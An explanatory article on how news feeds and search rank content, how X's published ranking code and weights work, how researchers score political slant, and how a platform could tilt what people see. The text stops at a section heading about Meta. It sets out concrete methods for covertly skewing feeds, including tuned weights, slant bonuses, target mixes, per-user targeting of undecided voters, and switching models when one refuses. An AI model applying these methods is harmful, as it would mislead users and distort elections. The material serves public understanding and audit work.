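# Personalised news and political slant: how algorithms choose what people read, and whether platforms could tilt it

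## How do feeds and search engines choose what each person reads?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user from a much larger pool. Social media feeds, video sites and many news apps use recommender systems, and search engines use similar software. AI assistants now select and summarise news too. Newspaper editors once made one selection for all their readers, whereas this software makes a separate selection for each person, many times a day. Political slant is the degree to which an item, a source or a whole feed leans towards one political side, on a stated scale. Selection alone can introduce slant, so two people with the same interest in an election can see quite different accounts of it on the same day.

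The 2025 *Digital News Report*, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, found that social and video networks had overtaken television as a source of news in the United States. In the previous week, 54% of Americans had got news from social and video networks, 50% from television and 48% from news sites and apps. Across all 48 markets surveyed, 7% of people used AI chatbots for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25. AI use has grown quickly since then, so the chatbot figures are probably higher now.

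These routes differ in how much the software chooses. Someone who opens a newspaper's home page has chosen the paper, and its editors have chosen most of the stories. A search engine starts from a question the reader typed, while a feed uses only the reader's past behaviour. An assistant may reduce a dozen articles to one paragraph.

Personalisation means showing people different content because of who they are or what they have done. Many rankings are not personalised. For example, a "most read" box on a news site orders articles by number of clicks and is the same for every visitor. A chronological feed is partly personalised. It shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, so two people who follow the same accounts get the same feed, and each can trace every post to an account they chose to follow. In an algorithmic feed, a recommender system chooses and orders the posts,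 often from accounts the user does not follow, and the order depends on what the software has inferred about that user.

A search engine could favour one party without any personalisation, by putting that party's website first for everybody. A personalised feed could show all its users more of their own side (the worry for which Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble") and still have no overall political slant across the whole population.

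### What happens when someone opens X

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best view of how a feed works, because it has published much of its ranking code. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep theirs private. On 10 January 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to release the code. The company posted it ten days later, extended it on 15 May, and on 13 August added the ranking weights it uses in production. PPC Land (2026), a news site for marketers, pointed out that the January version had neither those weights nor a trained model, and the later releases still have gaps that limit what outsiders can check.

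When a user opens the app, it shows "For You", the default feed. The server loads the user's recent activity, such as likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns the ones from followed accounts. A model called Phoenix searches the rest of the platform.

Phoenix cannot process millions of posts afresh for every request, so it selects posts by similarity. One neural network turns the user's characteristics and history into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turns each post into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates. With vectors of only two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a post at (0.8, 0.2) give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A post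 at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.18 for the same user and probably does not become a candidate. Real vectors are much longer. Even the miniature model that X released in May for outsiders to run uses vectors of 256 numbers.

Training sets those numbers so that users end up near the kinds of posts they have reacted to before. Nobody assigns a meaning to any individual number. The documentation that X (2026) published with the code lists no field for party or ideology among the information the system has about a user. Even without such a field, training can group posts by political leaning. If people who like one party's politicians also tend to like the same commentators, training can place posts from all of them close together, and a user who has liked a few of those posts will get more.

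Filters then remove duplicates, posts over an age limit, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, subscriber-only posts the user cannot open, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words. These are yes-or-no rules, and several carry out the user's own instructions.

The remaining posts go to the ranking model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) that X adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. For each post, the model estimates how likely this particular user is to take each of 15 actions:

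- like, reply to, repost, quote or share the post
- click on it, open its photo, watch its video or linger over it
- visit the author's profile or follow the author
- mark the post "not interested", or mute, block or report

The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, partly to save computation. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the August code with the help of AI, found that a user who refreshes within three minutes may get posts from the same stored pool of scores. The author also counted about sixty predictions in the August version, including how many seconds a user will spend on a post.

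A single formula then turns the predictions into one number:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

A ranking weight is a number that sets how much a predicted action counts towards a post's score. X's documentation had said only that weights were positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones. The August release included the values. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) listed them for the Russian technology press. Some of the values are below.

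| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These weights multiply the probability that the viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. Many people misread them at first, and the claim spread that one report wipes out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X added an explanation to the code the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would have no visible effect on the score. At those average probabilities, the report term subtracts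 less than half of what the like term adds.

So coordinated reporting cannot simply subtract points from an opponent's post. According to Antipov, X's comments in the code add that a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and that it counts for ranking only if the post reached that person through the home feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious, and I think it is right that mass reports could still matter through moderation or through the data X uses to train the model, neither of which the formula covers.

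X tailors each person's feed mainly through the probabilities in this formula, which it predicts separately for each user. The weights are mostly the same for everyone, so an engineer who changes one generally changes the ranking for the whole platform at once. There are exceptions, such as the reply weight on two users' original posts, which rises from 5 to 20 when they follow each other.

The weighted sum is still not the final score. If one author has several posts in the running, the system marks down each post after the author's best-placed one, by a rule that tang-vu, in *X Algorithm Playbook*, copied from the code:

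multiplier = (1 − floor) × decay^position + floor

Position is 0 for the author's first post, 1 for the second, and so on. With the August settings, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Another step can lift a little-seen post by a small account to about fifteenth or sixteenth place, and a further step spreads out similar posts.

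The system then sorts posts by score and keeps the top 50. A final check removes deleted posts, spam and gore, with stricter rules for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and about 35 posts appear on the screen. X may also change their order slightly to keep advertisements away from unsuitable posts.

X describes the system as free of "every single hand-engineered feature", which refers to the model's inputs. The model learns what makes a post relevant from behaviour instead of from rules. People at X choose the weights, the repeated-author rule and the 75% factor, and they keep changing these numbers. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a marketer's AI-assisted reading of the December 2026 release, tracks the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August through three intermediate values to −55.72, by which time the like weight had reached 0.708. *What can we learn from Twitter's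 open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, draws on a file in the code that Twitter released in 2023. A reply counted as much as five retweets in August 2026 and, if that file was accurate, as much as 27 in 2023.

### How one weight can reorder a feed

An invented example with only three actions makes the effect of such changes easier to see. Let the weights be 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a report, and let the model make these predictions for one user and two posts:

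| | Like | Reply | Report | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.35 | −0.01 |

Post A scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35 and ranks first, even though the user is half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. If the reply weight is cut to 1, Post A scores 0.06 and Post B scores −0.01, so Post A ranks first. Post B ranks first whenever the reply weight is above about 3.3.

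None of these rules mentions politics. Post A could be a plain summary of a budget and Post B an attack on the finance minister, or both could be about football. But if one party's supporters write more of the posts that people argue with in a given country and month, raising the reply weight shows everyone more of that party's posts, and lowering it shows everyone fewer. This happens whether or not the engineer who changed the weight considered the effect.

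The example works the same way with X's own August weights of 0.5, 5 and −234 if the invented report probabilities are cut to a tenth, since real reports are so rare. Post B then scores about 0.18 to post A's 0.08, and A overtakes it once the reply weight drops below roughly 1.6.

A reply is also an ambiguous signal, because people reply both to posts they enjoy and to posts that anger them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. Mick found labels in X's code for posts that fish for replies, with a note that predicted replies to such posts do not count. The public code is missing one switch, so it is not certain that the rule is live.

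A post's reach cannot be calculated directly from its score. Twitter's 2023 code showed that paying subscribers' posts had their scores multiplied by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that the gain in audience could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold. A higher score brings a post more viewers, whose reactions feed into later predictions, and this feedback differs for each post and user. In the example above, doubling Post B's score would change nothing for a user who already sees it first. Measuring the actual effect requires an experiment on live users, which the platform can run but outsiders usually cannot.

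### How search differs

A search engine also gathers candidates, scores them and sorts them, but it works from a query, which largely determines the results. Two people who type the same senator's name will see many of the same results.

The remaining differences come largely from location, language, and search history and clicks. Google's explanation of its search engine gives the example of "football", which brings up American football in Chicago and the Premier League in London. For news, location can determine which local paper appears, and language determines which country's press the engine draws on. Past searches and clicks can also affect the order of results if the user has left that setting on.

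The wording of a search query can be political. "Estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same American tax, but its Republican opponents prefer the second phrase, and pages that use it tend to share their view. A search engine that only matched words would therefore give people different slants depending on which phrase they typed. It is hard to say whether the engine or the searcher would be responsible for that difference. Selective exposure, people's tendency to choose sources that agree with them, can begin with their choice of search terms.

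### How researchers score slant

To tell whether a change of weights moved a feed to the left or right, researchers have to give each post or source a political position. The easiest way is to look at who shares it. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), three researchers at Facebook, did this in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. They took some 10 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles, placed them on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), and gave each news story the average position of the people who shared it. Fox News's site scored +0.80 and the Huffington Post's scored −0.65.

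This method can cover millions of links without anyone reading them, but it measures the politics of the audience. A hunting magazine whose readers are mostly conservative will score as conservative even if it never mentions a politician. The Facebook researchers cautioned that their score was not a measure of media slant.

Expert ratings are based on the content of articles. Ad Fontes Media, an American company, has panels of three analysts (one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one in the centre) score individual articles, and uses the scores to rate each outlet. AllSides, also American, sorts outlets into five groups from left to right, partly through surveys in which readers judge articles without knowing where they appeared. People who read the articles can notice framing and tone that a count of shares misses. But reading is slow, so researchers usually apply one score to everything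 an outlet publishes, and its report on a flood gets the same score as its editorial on abortion. The scales are also based on American politics, so a party that counts as centre-right in Germany has no obvious place on them.

Software can score the political slant of the text itself. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, identified phrases, such as "death tax", that Republicans and Democrats in Congress used at different rates, then measured how often American newspapers used each side's phrases. Later classifiers learn from thousands of human-labelled examples. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to read, rank, summarise and write content, can score a text with only an instruction. Le Mens and Gallego (2025), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked several LLMs to place political texts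 on a scale and averaged the answers. For the best models, the results correlated above 0.9 with benchmarks such as expert coding and votes in parliament.

That makes it practical to score every post in a feed separately, which matters on social media because most posts there don't link to a rated outlet. But politicians' texts are easy to score, since politicians mostly want their position to be clear. Posts that rely on sarcasm, screenshots or in-jokes are harder. An LLM may also recognise the name of an outlet or politician and score its reputation instead of the words, so a careful study would remove the names and check whether the scores change.

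Methods of measuring slant can disagree widely. *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) compared the think tanks and policy groups that news outlets cited with those that members of Congress cited. It ranked the news pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose opinion section is conservative, as the most liberal of the 20 outlets studied. AllSides has rated the same news pages as centre. The results can differ because an outlet may cite a source without favouring its side, and a panel of readers responds to much besides citations.

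Audience scores may also make the press look more divided than its articles are. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, had 749 people judge about 10,500 political articles from 15 large American outlets. The researchers found that, except when covering political scandals, the outlets mostly described events without casting either party in a clearly good or bad light. Swapping one outlet for another could therefore change a feed's slant a lot when measured by who shares the articles but only a little when measured by their content, so a finding about slant should always include how it was measured.

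A claim that a feed is neutral or slanted should also state a baseline, because neutrality only has meaning relative to one. Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 70 left-leaning posts and 30 right-leaning ones in a day, and the user's algorithmic feed shows 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning posts. Compared with an even split, the feed leans left. Compared with a chronological feed, it leans right, because right-leaning posts make up 40% of it instead of 30%. If the country had just voted 65% for left-wing parties, the feed would also lean slightly right of the electorate. All three descriptions are correct, so a politician can cite whichever one supports their complaint.

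Researchers usually use the chronological feed as their baseline and define amplification as how much more often the algorithm shows some content than that feed would. This comparison isolates the effect of ranking because the user and the day stay the same, but it misses the influence algorithms have already had on which accounts the user follows. X inserts suggestions of whom to follow into the feed, and its formula gives higher scores to posts that are likely to gain their author a new follower. After a few years, part of a user's chronological feed comes from accounts that an algorithm once recommended.

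## How could a platform change the political slant of what people see?

A platform can change the slant of a feed at any stage from gathering posts to showing them. Some changes need a political label, meaning anything in the system that marks a post, account or outlet as left or right. Others work without one, and an outsider who read the code for them would find nothing about politics.

### Sources, suggestions and defaults

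A recommender system can rank only what is in its pool, so a platform's first choice is which sources to admit. Newspapers treat this as ordinary editing. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice at Aftenposten, Norway's largest newspaper. Editors choose by hand which articles the ranking software may use, place the first four articles on the front page themselves, and give each article a "news value" that feeds into its score. A news app makes a similar choice when it decides which outlets count as news. This takes only a list of approved outlets, with no need to label individual articles. Readers are unlikely to notice an exclusion, because a dropped outlet looks the same as one that had no story that day. The outlet's staff probably will notice, since their traffic falls.

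A platform can also change what people see more slowly, by suggesting accounts to follow. It could tilt these suggestions simply by showing every new user a hand-picked list first, such as one party's politicians. Users can see their own suggestions, but someone would have to compare many new accounts to find a pattern.

The choice of default feed determines how many people any later adjustment reaches. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that X users have to switch away from "For You" manually. A platform can set a default without using political labels, and users can see which feed it chose.

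### Weights, boosts and filters

In the invented example above, the reply weight changed which of two posts came first without any reference to politics. An operator who wanted a particular tilt could try dozens of weight settings, score the resulting feeds for slant, and keep a setting that produced that tilt. Only the test would need political labels, so the live code would contain just an ordinary-looking number. Even if the platform published that number, outsiders couldn't tell from it why the operator chose it.

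*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested two ranking settings. One sets how much extra credit articles get for active engagement, such as highlighting passages, and the other sets how personalised the ranking is. The researchers recorded how 432 people chose among ten ranked articles on gender policy, vaccination, immigration and climate change, then used that behaviour in 1,000 simulations. Turning both settings up made the simulated audience more extreme and more polarised.

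A cruder method is to boost or demote named accounts. An engineer keeps a list of accounts and multiplies their scores by, say, 1.5 or 0.5. The list is the political label, and anyone who saw it would understand it at once. Boosting a topic requires a classifier or a set of keywords, and it can favour a party without naming it. If voters trust one party more on immigration and another on health care, showing everybody more immigration stories probably helps the first party.

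X's code can also bypass the ranking. Aras found in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that when a request to the server specifies a post, the system puts that post at the top of the feed. This is probably meant to show people the post behind a notification they have just tapped, but the company could use it to put any post at the top.

Filters remove posts outright. A filter can be openly political, such as a rule that drops posts about elections, or it can use a quality rating that happens to exclude more posts from one side. According to Aras, X has an AI model rate posts for quality and for "slop" (mass-produced filler), but the company has not published the model's instructions, and the public code does not show how the live feed uses the ratings. An author may notice that a post got almost no views, but readers have no sign that anything is missing.

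### Training and written instructions

A ranking model's predictions depend on the data its engineers train it on and on what they train it to predict. Aftenposten's personal scores come from a model trained only on paying subscribers' clicks from the past 21 days, and only on articles with at least 100 clicks. Those are sensible technical choices, but an operator could also tilt a model through its training data, by leaving out one region's users or counting some people's reactions twice. The choice of what to predict matters too, because a model that predicts replies will rank different posts highly from one that predicts whether users will be glad they read something.

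Neither change requires a political label, and both are very hard to detect from outside the platform. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at the Leibniz-HBI media research institute in Hamburg, said that preferences were visible in X's earlier code, but that in the January 2026 release they can be part of the trained model. He argues that X's model has learned to favour angry posts, and that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of the reactions such posts attract. This is plausible, but nobody could check it from the release, which contained neither the training data nor the production model.

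A newer method is to give an LLM written instructions for ordering the posts. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the viewing histories of American YouTube users. The researchers rebuilt the list of 30 videos that YouTube would have suggested after each video, then had three LLMs reorder the lists. When told only to match the viewer's history, the models placed a video that shared a right-leaning viewer's politics above one that didn't 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. YouTube's own order did so 50% of the time, the same as chance. When the researchers added instructions to broaden the range of views and move conspiratorial or extreme videos down, the models' rates fell by 13 to 24 percentage points.

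Here the LLM does the labelling, so the operator needs no list or separate classifier. If the operator published its instruction to the LLM, outsiders could read it more easily than any of the other adjustments. But an unpublished instruction could change a whole platform's feed within minutes, without retraining or changes to the public code.

When Ghasemian and colleagues told three models to give priority to partisan content, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests, but GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight Qwen3.8 carried them out. An operator who met a refusal could therefore switch models. A neutral-sounding instruction can also have partisan effects. In a further test, all three models favoured the viewer's own side even though the instruction did not mention politics and every video was about the same subject.

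### One extra term in the score

Many of these methods amount to adding something to one side's scores. The simplest formula is:

adjusted score = engagement score + λ × slant score

The engagement score is the platform's usual prediction, the slant score is the post's political label, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose right-leaning posts have a slant score of 1 and left-leaning posts have 0, and that ten invented posts have these engagement scores:

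- Left-leaning: 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50
- Right-leaning: 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45

If the platform ranks items by engagement alone, the top five have predicted engagement scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, which add up to 4.00. Three of the five lean left and two lean right.

When λ is 0.10, the right-leaning posts' scores rise to 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, and the top five contain two left-leaning posts and three right-leaning ones. The only change is that the right-leaning post with a predicted engagement of 0.65 replaces the left-leaning post at 0.70. Without the bonus, the predicted engagement of the five adds up to 3.95, a loss of just over 1%.

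Larger tilts cost more for each post they move:

| λ | Top five | Total predicted engagement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 left, 2 right | 4.00 | none |
| 0.10 | 2 left, 3 right | 3.95 | 1.25% |
| 0.30 | 1 left, 4 right | 3.70 | 7.5% |
| 0.50 | 5 right | 3.25 | 18.75% |

If the two labels are swapped, the same arithmetic gives the left its majority for the same loss in total score. Pushing the original list further to the left loses more, because λ has to fall below −0.15 before a fourth left-leaning post gets in, and the total then drops to 3.85. The size of the loss depends on how close the scores are around the cut-off. A platform with thousands of nearly equal candidates for each screen can probably tilt a feed quite far before the effect is visible in its engagement figures.

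The tilt also put a right-leaning post in first place, and people click more on what they see first. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) showed 370 Americans lists of ten articles in random order and let them open one from each list. The top article got 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. In the researchers' model, moving an article from last place to first more than doubled its chance of a click.

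In a second round of the experiment, the researchers also displayed random numbers of likes and shares. Articles with the lowest like counts got 7.2% of clicks and those with the highest got 21%. The effect of boosting a post could therefore grow, because a post that more people see collects more likes, and a high count attracts more clicks. A platform could also tilt people's choices by changing which posts have their counts displayed, without reordering them.

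### The same tilt for everyone, or a different one for each person

In the example, λ is the same for every user, so a researcher who compares a few hundred feeds with their chronological versions has a fair chance of detecting the tilt. But the operator could also set λ separately for each user, keeping it at zero for most people and tilting only the feeds of, say, undecided voters in close districts.

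If the operator gave 5% of users the all-right list from the table and everyone else the original, the share of right-leaning posts across the platform would rise from 40% to 43%, and total predicted engagement would fall by less than 1%. The platform-wide average would change little, even though those users' feeds would change drastically. If the operator pushed some users left and others right, the average might not change at all.

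To target a tilt, a platform has to guess each user's politics, which it can do from their reading history. Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Political Coordinates*, trained a network to separate the part of an article's text that predicts its political leaning from the part that doesn't. They averaged the political part over everything a user had read, giving more weight to articles the user was more likely to engage with. They then measured the user's distance from nine profiles of typical Americans, such as a "solid liberal" or a "core conservative", which they built from a Pew Research Center survey. Their recommender uses these distances as political coordinates to find people with different leanings and suggest what those people read.

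Earl and colleagues want to use their method to show people views they have been missing, and they tested it on simulated users. The method's coordinates would work just as well for identifying readers who are close to changing sides. An operator can also ask users about their politics directly. The recommender in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) starts with a questionnaire about the user's political stance and interest in 11 topics, then adjusts as the user votes articles up or down.

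Aras found that X's published code has a step that guesses the viewer's gender, with a confidence score, and a slot for other demographic data. The request for the feed includes both, but the code does not show what X does with them.

### Ranking towards a target mix

The λ formula moves one side's items up the list but sets no target for how much of the list they should fill. A platform could instead set a target mix for the finished list. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), written while Steck worked at Netflix, describes a widely used way to do this.

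Steck started with the example of a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A system that aims only for accuracy may recommend no action films to this viewer, although it seems natural that they should make up about 30% of the recommendations. The viewer picks romances 2.33 times as often as action films. In the film data that Steck used, the most popular film in a genre was only about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth most popular. The viewer is therefore slightly more likely to choose the tenth romance than the top action film, so a list of ten recommendations would contain only romances. In the same way, a reader whose clicks are 70% left-leaning could end up with an entirely left-leaning feed.

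Steck's remedy is to score the list as a whole:

list score = (1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × distance from the target mix

λ runs from 0, where the software ignores the target, to 1, where it ignores relevance. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. To compute it, the software multiplies each category's target share by the logarithm of the ratio of target share to actual share, then adds up the results. It is zero when the two mixes match and grows quickly when a category that should be there is nearly absent. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the software starts with an empty list and keeps adding whichever item gives the best list score.

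Steck used the viewer's own history as the target, but the formula works with any target. The table below shows the formula's results for the ten invented posts, with three different targets and λ set to 0.9.

| Target (left/right) | Distance of 3 left, 2 right | Distance of 2 left, 3 right | Distance of 1 left, 4 right | Best list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's past reading, 60/40 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 3 left, 2 right |
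| Even balance, 50/50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 3 left, 2 right |
| Owner's preference, 20/80 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 left, 4 right |

The software is the same in all three rows, and only the two numbers in the first column differ. Five places can't be split evenly, so when the target is an even split, the software breaks the tie by choosing the list with more engagement.

Steck also warned that matching people's past could keep them in a filter bubble, and proposed blending the target:

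blended target = β × general mix + (1 − β) × user's past mix

The general mix could be an even split or the average of all users, and β sets how much it counts. A platform's owner could substitute a preferred mix and keep β small, so that each feed still looked personal and its slant differed only a little from what the user's history would suggest.

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey with the same main title as Steck's paper, describes how researchers have since used calibration to work on diversity, bias and fairness. The software is easy to get, as *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) presents an open toolkit that can re-rank news towards whatever distribution a publisher chooses.

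*Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a publisher set one target mix of article categories for the whole readership. The method multiplies each article's predicted probability by the target share of its category divided by the current share, then rescales the results. Suppose 40% of the articles a platform recommended were right-leaning and the rest left-leaning, and the owner wanted 60% to be right-leaning. The method would multiply the probabilities of right-leaning articles by 1.5 and those of left-leaning articles by about 0.67 before rescaling. Kruse and colleagues tested it on categories such as crime and sport at the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, but not on political labels.

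Their results show that a platform can come close to a target overall while individual lists stay far from it. With a target based on the editors' own selection of articles, the new method cut the distance for all recommendations combined from 0.28 to 0.05, but the average distance for a single reader's top ten fell only from 3.80 to 3.42. Steck's method brought individual lists much closer to the target (0.50) but left the combined mix at 0.24. An owner who cared only about the combined mix could therefore shift it while leaving most people's feeds much as they were.

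### What re-ranking costs in clicks

Most measurements of the accuracy lost come from records of past clicks. Researchers re-rank the articles and check whether the ones people clicked still come near the top. In Steck's film data, the original ranking's top ten included 20.9% of the films that viewers went on to play. Setting λ at 0.5 cut the distance from the target by about 60% and lowered that share only to 19.9%. At 0.99 the share fell to 9.0%, so most of the loss came in the last part of the shift, as in the invented example.

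News data show a similar curve. In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) used a formula of the same form as the λ formula, but its score measured how closely an article's framing (economic, moral, legal and so on) matched what the reader had clicked before. A negative λ therefore brings in articles with unfamiliar framing. The table gives the percentage chance that the system ranks an article the reader clicked above one the reader ignored.

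| λ | Brazilian news | Danish news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.1 | 61.4 |
| −0.1 | 77.7 | 61.0 |
| −0.4 | 75.2 | 59.6 |
| −1.0 | 66.8 | 56.3 |

Kruse and colleagues found that moving recommendations towards the editors' mix made their system better at predicting clicks, while moving towards equal shares for all categories generally made it worse. When Ghasemian and colleagues instructed LLMs to broaden the range of views, the lists lost most of the relevance the models had gained, but they still matched viewers' interests at least as well as YouTube's order did.

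However, past clicks only imperfectly predict what live readers will click. *ZoRRO* (2026) reports a six-day test on Ekstra Bladet's website in which the system that ranked best on past data got fewer live clicks than an older one. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) reports a ten-day live test with about 400,000 users in which two ways of making recommendations more varied cut the click rate by about 37% and 46%. Those users were choosing cultural activities, not news, but the result is a reason to doubt that re-ranking always has little effect on clicks.

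The largest live test on political content found much smaller losses in use. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 9,386 Americans install a browser extension that changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers for six months around the 2024 election. They compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. One inserted news on topics that matched the user's interests, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, and some of the others favoured posts likely to appeal across party lines. For all five combined, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X.

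Click rates can mislead as well. In a 34-day test with about 58,000 subscribers, Aftenposten gave personal relevance a fifth of the weight in its ranking. The share of displayed articles that people opened rose from about 52% to 60%. But by Holzleitner and colleagues' count, the number of clicks barely changed, from about 336,000 to 339,000, while readers saw 12% fewer articles. An operator watching only the click rate could miss a rise or fall in how much people read.

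None of these experiments tilted a feed towards one party, so they give only a rough idea of how much an owner would lose by doing so. An owner would probably lose little from a modest tilt, especially on a platform with plenty of good posts from both sides.

### What limits a tilt

Wrong labels weaken any method that depends on them. If a classifier mislabels 20% of the posts on each side, right-leaning posts get on average 80% of the intended boost, λ, and left-leaning posts get 20%. The gap between the sides is 60% of λ, and it disappears if half the posts are mislabelled. LLMs now judge political lean well. The scores that Ghasemian and colleagues used correlated at 0.92 with human ratings. Subtler judgements are less reliable. When their labelling model flagged a video as conspiratorial or extreme, human raters rejected the flag 38% of the time. Classifiers also become less accurate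 when used on another country's news. The framing classifier that Dattawad and colleagues used was right 67% of the time on the American material it was built for and 53% of the time on Portuguese-language news.

An operator can raise λ to make up for random classifier errors, but errors that follow a pattern are harder to fix. For example, if the classifier mistakes sarcastic attacks on a politician for praise, the platform will promote some of the posts it meant to demote.

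Users can also scroll past what the platform promotes. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of a mobile news app, cautions that an article in a recommendation list may never have reached the reader's screen, let alone been read. The slant of a feed can therefore differ a good deal from the slant of what its user takes in. If users keep ignoring the promoted posts in a system that learns from behaviour, the model predicts less engagement for those posts, and the operator has to keep raising λ to maintain their position in the feed.

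Finally, ranking can only promote material that exists. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examined YouTube's recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign and labelled the 1,000 political channels that appeared most often. Only five were moderate left, two were centrist and two were neutral, with far larger numbers on the far left and far right. If a re-ranker had been set to fill a third of those recommendations from the centre, it would have had to show the same two channels repeatedly, or the operator would have had to widen the pool at the start of the pipeline to include channels that few people had chosen to watch.

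## Have platforms deliberately raised or lowered political content?

Platforms have used several of these methods on political content, and some have said so publicly. There is much less proof that any of them did it to help one party. The evidence ranges from company statements and published code to leaked documents, reporters' unnamed sources and unexplained jumps in view counts.

### Facebook's ranking of political news

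In late 2017 Facebook's engineers were preparing to cut the amount of political news in the feed. Citing people familiar with the matter, the *Wall Street Journal* article *How Mark Zuckerberg Learned Politics* (Seetharaman and Glazer, 2020) reported that policy executives worried the change would hit right-leaning publishers such as the Daily Wire too hard. According to the article, the engineers reworked it so that left-leaning sites, including the magazine *Mother Jones*, lost more than originally planned, and Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, approved the result. Facebook replied that it had not made changes intending to affect individual publishers.

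*Mother Jones* wrote that its traffic from Facebook was 37% lower in the six months after the change than in the six months before. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that news would shrink from about 5% of the feed to about 4%, a cut of one fifth for publishers as a whole. Nobody outside Facebook has the data to work out how much of the magazine's loss came from the reworking.

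If the report is right, Facebook chose between versions of a ranking change partly by comparing their effects on each political side. The executives reportedly wanted to avoid a disproportionate loss for conservative publishers, which is not quite the same as wanting Republicans to win.

Around the 2020 US election, Facebook introduced temporary "break glass" measures, which it had prepared for an emergency. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described one of them in the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. Facebook gave each news publisher a secret quality score, and a few days after the vote it raised the weight of that score in the ranking. The stated aim was to limit false claims about the election. CNN, NPR and the *New York Times* became more visible. Partisan pages on both sides became less visible, including Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats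 on the left. Facebook confirmed the change and said it had always meant it to be temporary. The measures complicate the experiments that academics were running at the time with Meta, Facebook's parent company.

Conservatives have a stronger complaint about that autumn. On 14 October 2020 the *New York Post* published a story based on files from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. A Facebook spokesman said the same day that the company was reducing the story's distribution until fact-checkers reviewed it. In an August 2024 letter to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, Zuckerberg wrote that the FBI had warned the company about a possible Russian operation involving the Biden family, that the story had turned out not to be Russian disinformation, and that Facebook should not have demoted it. The company has therefore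 admitted limiting a story that could have hurt one candidate three weeks before an election, but the letter does not show that it did so to help Biden.

### Meta's retreat from politics, and its return

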